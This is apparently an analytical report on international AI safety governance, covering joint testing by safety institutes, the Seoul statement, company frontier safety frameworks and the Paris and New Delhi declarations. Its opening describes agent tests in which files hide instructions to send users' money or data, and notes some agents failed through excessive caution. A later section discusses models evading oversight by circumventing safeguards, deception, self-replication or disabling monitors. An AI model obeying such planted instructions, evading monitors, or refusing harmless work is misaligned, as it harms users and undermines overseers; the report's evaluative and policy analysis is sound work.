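The July 2025 exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. In one kind of test, a user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no money could move. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that an agent passed this kind of test if it did not carry out the hidden instruction,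 but failed if it refused the harmless task outright.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports low pass rates for the two agents tested. The better agent reached about 57% in its best language and the other about 35%, whereas the highest rates in the earlier conversational tests were around 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed. Some failures came from excessive caution or an inability to use the tools, so a failed test does not always mean that the agent did harm. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient.

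In the cybersecurity part, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. More capable models would probably have worked around the faults, but the results may still understate what these models could do.

In the first of the two later exercises, in February 2025, Japan co-led and ran models, while South Korea ran none. In the second, in July, South Korea tested the effect of different settings and model sizes, while Japan has no recorded model runs. Adan and colleagues caution that a missing record does not prove that an institute did nothing. They also argue that helping with a joint test is different from being able to evaluate a model independently, because the lead institutes ran the main tests and built the scoring tools. By that standard, Japan and South Korea have each shown once that they can run their own tests within the network.

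None of these exercises was the kind of test the leaders discussed at Bletchley. The models named in the first two were already public, and all three were meant to improve methods. Governments still depend on their own arrangements with companies to check unreleased models.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The ten members stayed the same, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented evaluation largely as a way to build public trust and encourage adoption.

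The United States gave a more political reason for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also has a mandate to help industry write voluntary standards. The United States had not taken part in the July 2025 exercise, so its continued presence under the new name has some value to the other members, even on these terms.

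By February 2026 the members of the network, which began as one of safety institutes, had agreed on several principles for evaluators, such as setting clear objectives, making tests repeatable and considering different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they had not settled the rather basic question of whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

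Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises independent evaluators on choosing existing tests, getting a model to perform at its best and checking automated scores against human judgement. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Those methods would matter most to a government worried that a model could help someone build a weapon. The members may cover them later and intend to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

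The Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. The workshop fits the Statement of Intent's item on strengthening one another's capacity, though on a small scale.

### What the Dutch absence changes

On paper, the Netherlands misses little. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, whose agenda already includes tools for safety testing and expertise within government. No Dutch leader attended the session, but the plan to share test outcomes extends to "other countries" where companies will deploy a model, which would include the Netherlands. Dutch officials can also read the network's published reports and guidance.

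The absence of a Dutch member matters more in the testing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, represents the whole EU in the network and was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A Dutch institute with its own seat could propose tasks and run models, as France's did in the same exercise.

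The Netherlands could also supply Dutch speakers. Members chose the languages for the 2025 exercises partly based on which ones their institutes' staff spoke fluently, and neither exercise included Dutch. The network therefore has no published results on how well safeguards work in Dutch or how often an AI judge misreads Dutch answers. The Japanese results suggest that English scores may not apply to Dutch.

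An EU country can join the network of safety institutes separately, as France has done alongside the Commission. Kenya joined without having been named in Seoul. The Netherlands has had no institute to send. In September 2026, Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed creating one, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026).

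## The Seoul ministers' statement and the company commitments on severe risk

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, which names all three countries, is the most specific of the summit texts on frontier risk. In it, the ministers described abilities that would make a model dangerous and planned to determine when the risks become severe. The day before, sixteen AI companies had signed a separate document on severe risks, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

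### Risk frameworks and outside evaluations

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognised that governments have a role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available" in their own jurisdictions. A Dutch framework could therefore apply to an American chatbot sold in Amsterdam. It would not have to apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff, even one more capable than anything on the market.

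The ministers also recognised that governments have an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", but only for models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. Six months earlier, the UK had recorded the governments' role as seeing that such evaluations are carried out. Promoting evaluations is a weaker commitment, since a government can fund research on evaluation methods or recommend outside testing without anyone testing a model. But the Seoul statement included countries that had been absent from the leaders' session at Bletchley, such as the Netherlands.

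The third role in the paragraph is to help identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The ministers suggested criteria for assessing risk, including a model's capabilities and propensities, resistance to attack, foreseeable misuse and how many people it reaches. They did not include training compute, although the EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold.

### The dangers the ministers named

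In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They did not explain how much help is meaningful. Repeating a textbook probably would not count, but working out why a terrorist's laboratory procedure keeps failing probably would, and competent testers could disagree about cases in between.

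The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with existing obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state actors. They added no new obligations and did not discuss help for a state's own weapons programme.

In paragraph 1.4 the ministers turned to models that evade human oversight. They named three ways this could happen:

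- circumventing safeguards
- manipulating and deceiving people
- replicating and adapting autonomously, without explicit human approval

Autonomous replication means an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. The term is much more precise than the countries' wording at Bletchley, which mentioned only "unintended issues of control".

The paragraph covers a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, and evaluators need a different test for each. They can test capability by instructing a model to switch off a monitoring program and checking whether it succeeds. For propensity, they have to give the model an ordinary task while it has access to the monitor, and check whether it interferes without being asked.

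Cyberattacks are missing from both paragraphs, although the Bletchley countries had been especially concerned about cybersecurity. Many of the companies that signed commitments in Seoul do treat cyberattacks as a severe risk.

The ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic models, including by working with developers on safeguards. Although "necessity" is a strong word, this wording recognises a need rather than making a commitment. The UK government used stronger wording in its press release, saying that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards.

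The rest of the safety part is milder. In paragraph 1.5, the ministers acknowledged the importance of "constructive dialogue" with developers. In 1.6, they planned to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing as well as share datasets. The guidance on automated evaluation that the network of institutes completed in July 2026 is a fair example of such work, though the Netherlands had no seat of its own in the network.

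### Where the ministers were "committed"

The word "committed" appears four times in the AI Seoul Summit text, always in the parts on innovation and inclusion.

| Paragraph | Subject | Ministers' wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Frameworks for managing risk | "recognize our role" | Recognition |
| 1.2 | Outside evaluations | "recognize our increasing role" | Recognition |
| 1.4 | Preventing misuse and misalignment | "acknowledge the necessity" | Recognition |
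| 1.6 | Sharing datasets, writing testing guidelines | "plan to" | Intention |
| 2.3 | Access to AI resources for small firms and researchers | "committed" (twice) | Intention |
| 3.2 | AI education and digital literacy | "committed" | Intention |
| 3.3 | Advances in AI technologies | "committed" | Intention |
| W2 | Future scientific reports on AI risk | "resolve to work together" | Undertaking |
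| W3 | Thresholds for severe risk | "plan to", "with the ambition of" | Intention |

The strongest verb about risk is "resolve" in paragraph W2, where it applies to reports. Governments can keep that promise by continuing to support the International AI Safety Report, as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all done.

The verbs probably differ because most governments already pay for AI education and research, so committing to them changes little, whereas a commitment to restrict dangerous models could force a government to write a law or confront a company. Even so, the ministers committed to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies" but only recognised a role in managing the risks of those advancements. Chips appear only once, in paragraph 2.4, where the ministers encouraged companies to use low-power ones.

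### The plan to set severe-risk thresholds

Paragraph W3 comes closest to a dated promise on frontier risk. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France, which opened less than nine months later.

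The ministers planned to collaborate. They hoped to produce proposals, which governments would have had to consider but not necessarily adopt. No country or organisation had the job of writing a draft. If Japan had sent experts to two workshops that produced nothing, it would still have acted consistently with the paragraph. A government that did no work on thresholds would have departed from the paragraph, but nobody was checking whether governments did this work.

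A severe-risk threshold marks the point at which safeguards become necessary, so a developer could still release a model beyond it once the safeguards were good enough. In the press release, the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe.

Public accounts of the plan overstated it. The UK government described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers did not write that the thresholds would be shared. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further. In the literature on AI risk, a red line usually means a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and the ministers did not plan to set any such limits.

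### What governments had by the Paris summit

Much of the work on thresholds took place through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries to which Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all belong. The OECD opened a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems in the summer of 2024, then surveyed experts in September and October. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part and rated up to 98 statements.

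The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They disagreed about how to choose a particular threshold, how many to set and what role training compute should play. The survey therefore gave governments a list of desirable qualities for a threshold but did not provide a specific one.

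In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes the Japanese and South Korean institutes, described good risk assessment in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. Assessments should, for example, be reproducible and transparent. An institute can follow this advice without deciding how much risk is too much.

In January 2025, as the deadline approached, the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and its partners published a report calling on participants in the Paris summit to supplement the companies' voluntary promises with concrete thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, describe that report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and offer their own recommendations, arguing for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety.

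On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK institute held a two-hour session near Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ministers' ambition from Seoul. The speakers came from AI companies, research groups, the nuclear and aviation fields, the UK institute and the EU AI Office, but none represented the Japanese, South Korean or Dutch government. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account of the session, ends with open questions, such as how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then, but the organisers wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process".

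The statement governments adopted at the Paris summit contains no thresholds either. Almost a year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had published an authoritative and generally accepted set of the kind the ministers had described. The three governments had expressed only a plan and an ambition, so they did not clearly break a promise, but they did not carry out the plan on schedule.

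### Why the thresholds are hard to set

Lack of political will is part of the explanation, but there is also a technical problem. Participants in the February session compared AI with aviation. US regulators require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. They can use such a number because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. Frontier models are new by definition, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents. Some participants were unconvinced, pointing out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

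A threshold for risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, whereas a capability threshold describes something a model can do. Testers can measure capabilities, but what governments ultimately care about is risk, and it is difficult to get from one to the other. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a new model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successes would rise from one a year to three. A careful experiment might reveal the rise from 1% to 3%, but no test of the model can show how many people will try. If the true number were one person a year, the same model would add an expected 0.02 successes. (These numbers are invented.)

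Someone would still have to decide whether the added risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement. Governments have a good reason to take part, since companies would otherwise make that judgement about their own products.

### Later government texts

Governments have since discussed thresholds again without setting any. In September 2026 the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the Dutch prime minister among the signatories and Japan among the countries that had not signed. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, which goes well beyond "promoting" evaluations. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would bring states together when AI capabilities cross "agreed-upon thresholds". Those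 states would first have to agree on the thresholds, as the ministers in Seoul had set out to do.

On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the Paris summit's statement of February 2025. The signatories include Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. The published list of signatories is better evidence than Ziegler's report that Japan's prime minister did not sign the closing document.

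The signatories of this declaration are "committed" to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Japan and the Netherlands have now applied to safety a word that the ministers in Seoul used only for innovation and inclusion. The framework is to cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. But the signatories set no threshold and no date for the framework, and they credited the companies' Seoul commitments rather than the ministers' plan.

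Some regulators have left developers to set the thresholds. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A Californian law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes both provisions. These provisions make it harder for a company to have no threshold, but let it choose where the threshold lies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) traced the effort to define intolerable AI risks back to the two Seoul documents and described continuing calls for clear, verifiable thresholds.

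### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are firmer than anything the ministers wrote about risk. The companies "undertake" to develop frontier models responsibly and to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. This is a real commitment because outsiders can check whether a company published its framework by the deadline. The companies made it to the public voluntarily, with no contract or penalty to enforce it.

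AGORA's database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments, under which each company will set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company will also explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, monitor how close its models are to crossing them and assess whether any model has crossed them.

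The companies also promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds. Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The company may release it if safeguards reliably prevent it from giving that help. If people keep getting around the safeguards and nothing else works, the company has promised to withhold the model, and possibly to stop developing it.

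The companies do promise to halt, but each decides where its threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it. A company that sets a very high threshold may never have to stop. The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons.

Governments have a small part in this arrangement. Each company will take advice on thresholds, where appropriate, from its "home government" (the government of the country where it has its headquarters) and share with it details the company cannot publish. Naver, an internet company, and Samsung Electronics were among the first 16 signatories, according to the UK government, so South Korea's is the home government for both. No Japanese or Dutch company was among those 16 or the four that joined later, so the arrangement gives the Japanese and Dutch governments no such access.

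No government promised to enforce the commitments. In the Seoul Declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders merely "note" them.

### Which companies have published frameworks

By December 2025, METR had counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had given the same number in May. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Naver were among the 12. Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung were among the eight that METR did not count. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, had published a framework.

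Some of the published frameworks lacked elements the companies had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

The thresholds also differ, for example on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" level includes a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Magic, an American start-up, has a threshold that includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A model could cross Magic's threshold by cutting an expert's costs, without being able to run a whole attack itself. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told Computer Weekly in 2024 that international agreement on red lines was "vital". Differences like this one support her point, because whether a model is released can depend on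 which company built it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues say may be natural in such a young field. But they also found the companies' promises so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews* recommends that independent reviewers check companies against their own frameworks. At the time, Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission such reviews.

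### Naver's two frameworks

Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and well before the deadline. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covers two dangers, misuse and loss of control. The company defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", a more drastic description than any in the ministers' statement.

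To assess the risk of loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It suggested using training compute as an indicator of performance. The sixfold increase triggers an evaluation but does not define what result would be intolerable, so it is not a severe-risk threshold.

For misuse, Naver sorted systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safeguards. It would deploy a general-purpose system with a high need only after adding safety measures. Its instruction for a special-purpose system with a high need was "Do not deploy AI systems". METR therefore credited Naver with conditions for halting deployment, but found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting development. Jackson and colleagues also found no threshold for cyber risk.

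Naver replaced this framework on 7 July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) focuses on the services it offers to the public, such as its shopping agent. The company explained that a service may now combine several models, some from other developers, and that the same model can be safe in one service and risky in another. The new framework covers threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination.

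The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar argument in Seoul during the 2024 summit. He said that "Risks are a function of the application, not the technology", according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). The argument works well for a shopping agent that gives bad advice, but less well for a model that can help make a weapon or copy itself to other computers, because such a model poses that danger wherever someone uses it.

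Naver's new framework no longer has a loss-of-control scale or quarterly evaluations of frontier systems. The old framework ruled out deployment in the worst case. For the riskiest services, the new one instead requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver will still determine whether a service meets its safety standards, but it does not specify what happens if one fails. As the Seoul commitments require, the company gave public reasons for shifting its focus to services, but it did not explain why it dropped the rule against deployment. Without that rule or any severe-risk thresholds, the new framework is further from the commitments than the old one was.

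### Samsung's framework and its chips

Samsung announced its five-page *AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, so it met the deadline if the document counts. The framework mainly concerns AI that runs on consumer devices such as phones. The company checks the quality of its data, tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has staff attack its systems to find weaknesses. If they find a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one.

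These checks are sensible for a phone, but Samsung set no thresholds for severe risk and no conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model, which is probably why METR left it out of the count. Samsung's page *AI Ethics* presents the framework as fulfilling a different promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Fourteen companies made that pledge on 22 May 2024, with much more general aims, such as developing AI responsibly and sharing its benefits fairly.

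Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework on severe risks, with no exception for signatories without a frontier model. The company could argue that the commitments apply only to frontier models and that AI for a phone is nowhere near the frontier. That would be a reasonable defence for having nothing to halt, but a weaker one for not publishing thresholds.

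Samsung's Seoul commitments cover the models it develops but not the chips it makes, which matter far more to frontier AI than its models do. Samsung can therefore sell high-bandwidth memory for accelerators that train another company's frontier model without breaking its commitments, even if that company has no safety framework.

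## The Paris Statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026

Governments adopted the Paris Statement on 11 February 2025. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all signed it, as did China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The final list has 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Early counts were lower. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, and the copy of the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also lists 58, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

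A year later the United States and the United Kingdom did endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less about frontier AI than the Paris Statement.

### Six priorities and few promises

The Paris signatories "affirmed" six main priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping AI innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
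- encouraging uses of AI that improve work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

In affirming the six priorities, the signatories recognised them but did not rank them. One government could act on the list by subsidising AI courses, and another by investigating a dominant cloud company. The list mentions safety only through the word "safe", one of seven adjectives it applies to AI.

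The Paris Statement then describes work "to deliver on these priorities". The first item is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which "Founding members have launched" to support projects on data, open models, auditing and computing power. Signatories that were not founding members took on no part of that work.

The signatories wrote that they "have discussed" energy, for the first time at a summit, which does not commit them to any further action. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency (IEA). On jobs, they wrote that they "recognize the need" for shared knowledge about AI's effects and mentioned a network of observatories, but did not specify who would run or pay for it.

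Two other clauses are firmer. In one, the signatories "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see, and will continue work on AI transparency. This clause states an intention, since a government with an existing programme on deepfakes could meet it by carrying on. In the other clause, the signatories promise to set up two UN bodies, which governments have since done.

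### Frontier risk in the Paris Statement

The statement covers earlier safety work in two sentences. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there".

In diplomatic writing, noting something means acknowledging that it exists without approving of it or promising to support it. A commentary published on eTrade for all, the website of a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce, said that noting the commitments was just short of ignoring them and far from endorsing them.

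The commitments in question are most naturally read as those the AI companies made at Seoul. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the signatories neither welcomed the frameworks that existed nor asked about the missing ones.

At Bletchley, the three governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Paris Statement contains nothing comparable and does not use the word "frontier". Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The Paris count overstates the attention to safety, since two of the six are the adjective "safe" in a list of virtues and another is the name of the Bletchley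 summit.

The Netherlands would still have had to rely on the Bletchley Declaration as a basis for joint action on a dangerous new model, because the Paris Statement adds only a reminder that companies had made some commitments.

The Paris signatories did not withdraw any earlier promises, and they could hardly claim to have disowned the results of summits they commended. The promises from Bletchley and Seoul therefore apply to Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to the same extent as before.

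### The argument over the wider agenda

The UK and the US, which both refused to sign, had different complaints. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Singh and colleagues report that the UK also thought the text did not go far enough on national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation" and suggested that large companies ask for safety rules partly to protect themselves from competitors.

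Cutting the language on severe risks did not persuade the United States to sign, and it probably made the text less attractive to the UK.

Critics saw a retreat from Bletchley's focus on risk. The commentary on eTrade for all said Paris ended that focus, though its writer welcomed the attention to jobs and economies. Before the New Delhi summit, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, contrasted Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm with India's decision to hold a summit about AI's "impact".

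The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* presented the meeting as building on the advances made at Bletchley and Seoul, to make AI more sustainable and direct it to the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron answered Vance by insisting on rules and a "framework of trust". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, spoke of the need to keep the global South from falling behind.

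Agnès Pannier-Runacher, then France's minister for the ecological transition, called the summit a turning point because it put the environment at the centre of an international AI meeting for the first time (French Ministry of Ecological Transition, *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path*, 2025).

The Paris Statement had room for at least a sentence on catastrophic harm, since the Bletchley Declaration had covered both the benefits of AI and its severe risks in a short text. The organisers' best argument for adding other subjects is that the Statement had more than twice as many signatories as the Declaration, most of them without a frontier developer. For these governments, whether their schools and hospitals will be able to use AI may well be more pressing than how an American company tests its next model. But that doesn't explain why the Statement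 left out catastrophic harm.

### Which side initiatives the three countries joined

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not founding members of the Public Interest AI Platform. The Paris Statement's sentence about the platform's launch therefore describes other countries' work, and signing the statement did not commit the three to fund the platform.

France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the summit with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. Ten governments supported it from the start, including South Korea and the UK, although the UK refused to sign the summit's main text.

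The list of supporting governments on the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Members & Supporters* has since grown to 14. South Korea is still on it, but Japan and the Netherlands are not. However, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the Dutch government's international AI strategy of July 2026, states that the Netherlands takes part in the "Sustainable AI Coalition". The Netherlands may take part without having registered as a supporter, or the list may be out of date. Companies and universities can belong in their own right, and those on the list include Philips, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Naver and LG AI Research.

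The Coalition for Sustainable AI describes itself as an informal network with no legal personality and no financial commitment from its members or supporters. South Korea's support shows some interest in the energy use of AI, but it does not oblige the country to build more efficient data centres or publish how much electricity its existing ones use.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Paris Statement's most definite promise, the signatories "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. UN member states had already agreed, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, to create both. The clause is an undertaking because outsiders can easily check whether these bodies exist.

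The General Assembly set out their terms in a resolution later in 2025. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel must present a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary to the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

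The United States opposed the panel when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The American representative demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

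Afterwards, Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU, its members (including the Netherlands) and several other countries (including South Korea). Japan did not join that statement but probably voted for the panel, since WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia did.

The panel's members serve until February 2029 in a personal capacity, so a Japanese or South Korean member does not represent their government. The panel will follow its preliminary report of July 2026 with a full report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report describes the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report.

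They also found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries, which helps explain why so many governments care about access to computing power.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

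The Global Dialogue's first sessions, in Geneva in July 2026, covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries with and without AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and human oversight. Brookings reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first.

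This ranking supports the Paris summit organisers' wider agenda, which seems to have matched what governments generally wanted. It also suggests that governments are less worried about safety than the researchers, companies and civil society groups that advise them. But the ranking covers governments as a whole, so it does not show what Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands put first.

The two bodies have therefore been set up as promised, but their future is uncertain. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the Geneva meeting had given many developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

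The Paris signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to align governance efforts and avoid duplication, but they have done less well on this. In addition to the AI summits and the two UN bodies, there is now a commission of political leaders and company executives, which the ITU launched in July 2026. In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

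In its strategy, the Dutch government complains that international forums on AI have multiplied and are often fragmented, and promises to assess each one critically for overlap. Yet its announcement of the strategy, *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), also lists "new coalitions and partnerships" among the main lines of action.

### The New Delhi Declaration and its seven pillars

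India released the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, a day later than most people expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands endorsed it, as did the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia.

The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Each pillar combines a broad aim with references to one or more voluntary initiatives. The table uses the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

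| Pillar | Initiative | Endorsers' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | "take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, for sharing technical tools and benchmarks | "recognize the development" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
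| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "take note" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | "take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" and "take note" |

The Paris Statement uses the verb "note" for the safety commitments, and the New Delhi Declaration uses it for nearly everything. The declaration also contains the word "voluntary" ten times in well under a thousand words.

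Only two phrases in the declaration sound like promises. The endorsers "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" for its benefits. Both are statements of intention, so broad that almost any government with an AI programme could claim to be acting on them. South Korea could act on the declaration by running an AI training scheme for foreign officials, and could cancel the scheme the next year without breaching the declaration.

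### The charter on access to AI resources

According to the declaration, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a "voluntary and non-binding framework" for promoting access to "foundational AI resources", supporting locally relevant innovation and strengthening AI ecosystems. It addresses the lack of such resources in poorer countries, where a university may have good researchers but no affordable computing power, little data in local languages and no model it can adapt.

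All 92 endorsers of the declaration took note of the charter, but Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations that endorsed the charter itself. Endorsing the declaration therefore does not commit Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands to the charter's aims, let alone to supplying a poorer country with chips. Access must also respect "national laws", so a government can keep any restrictions it already has.

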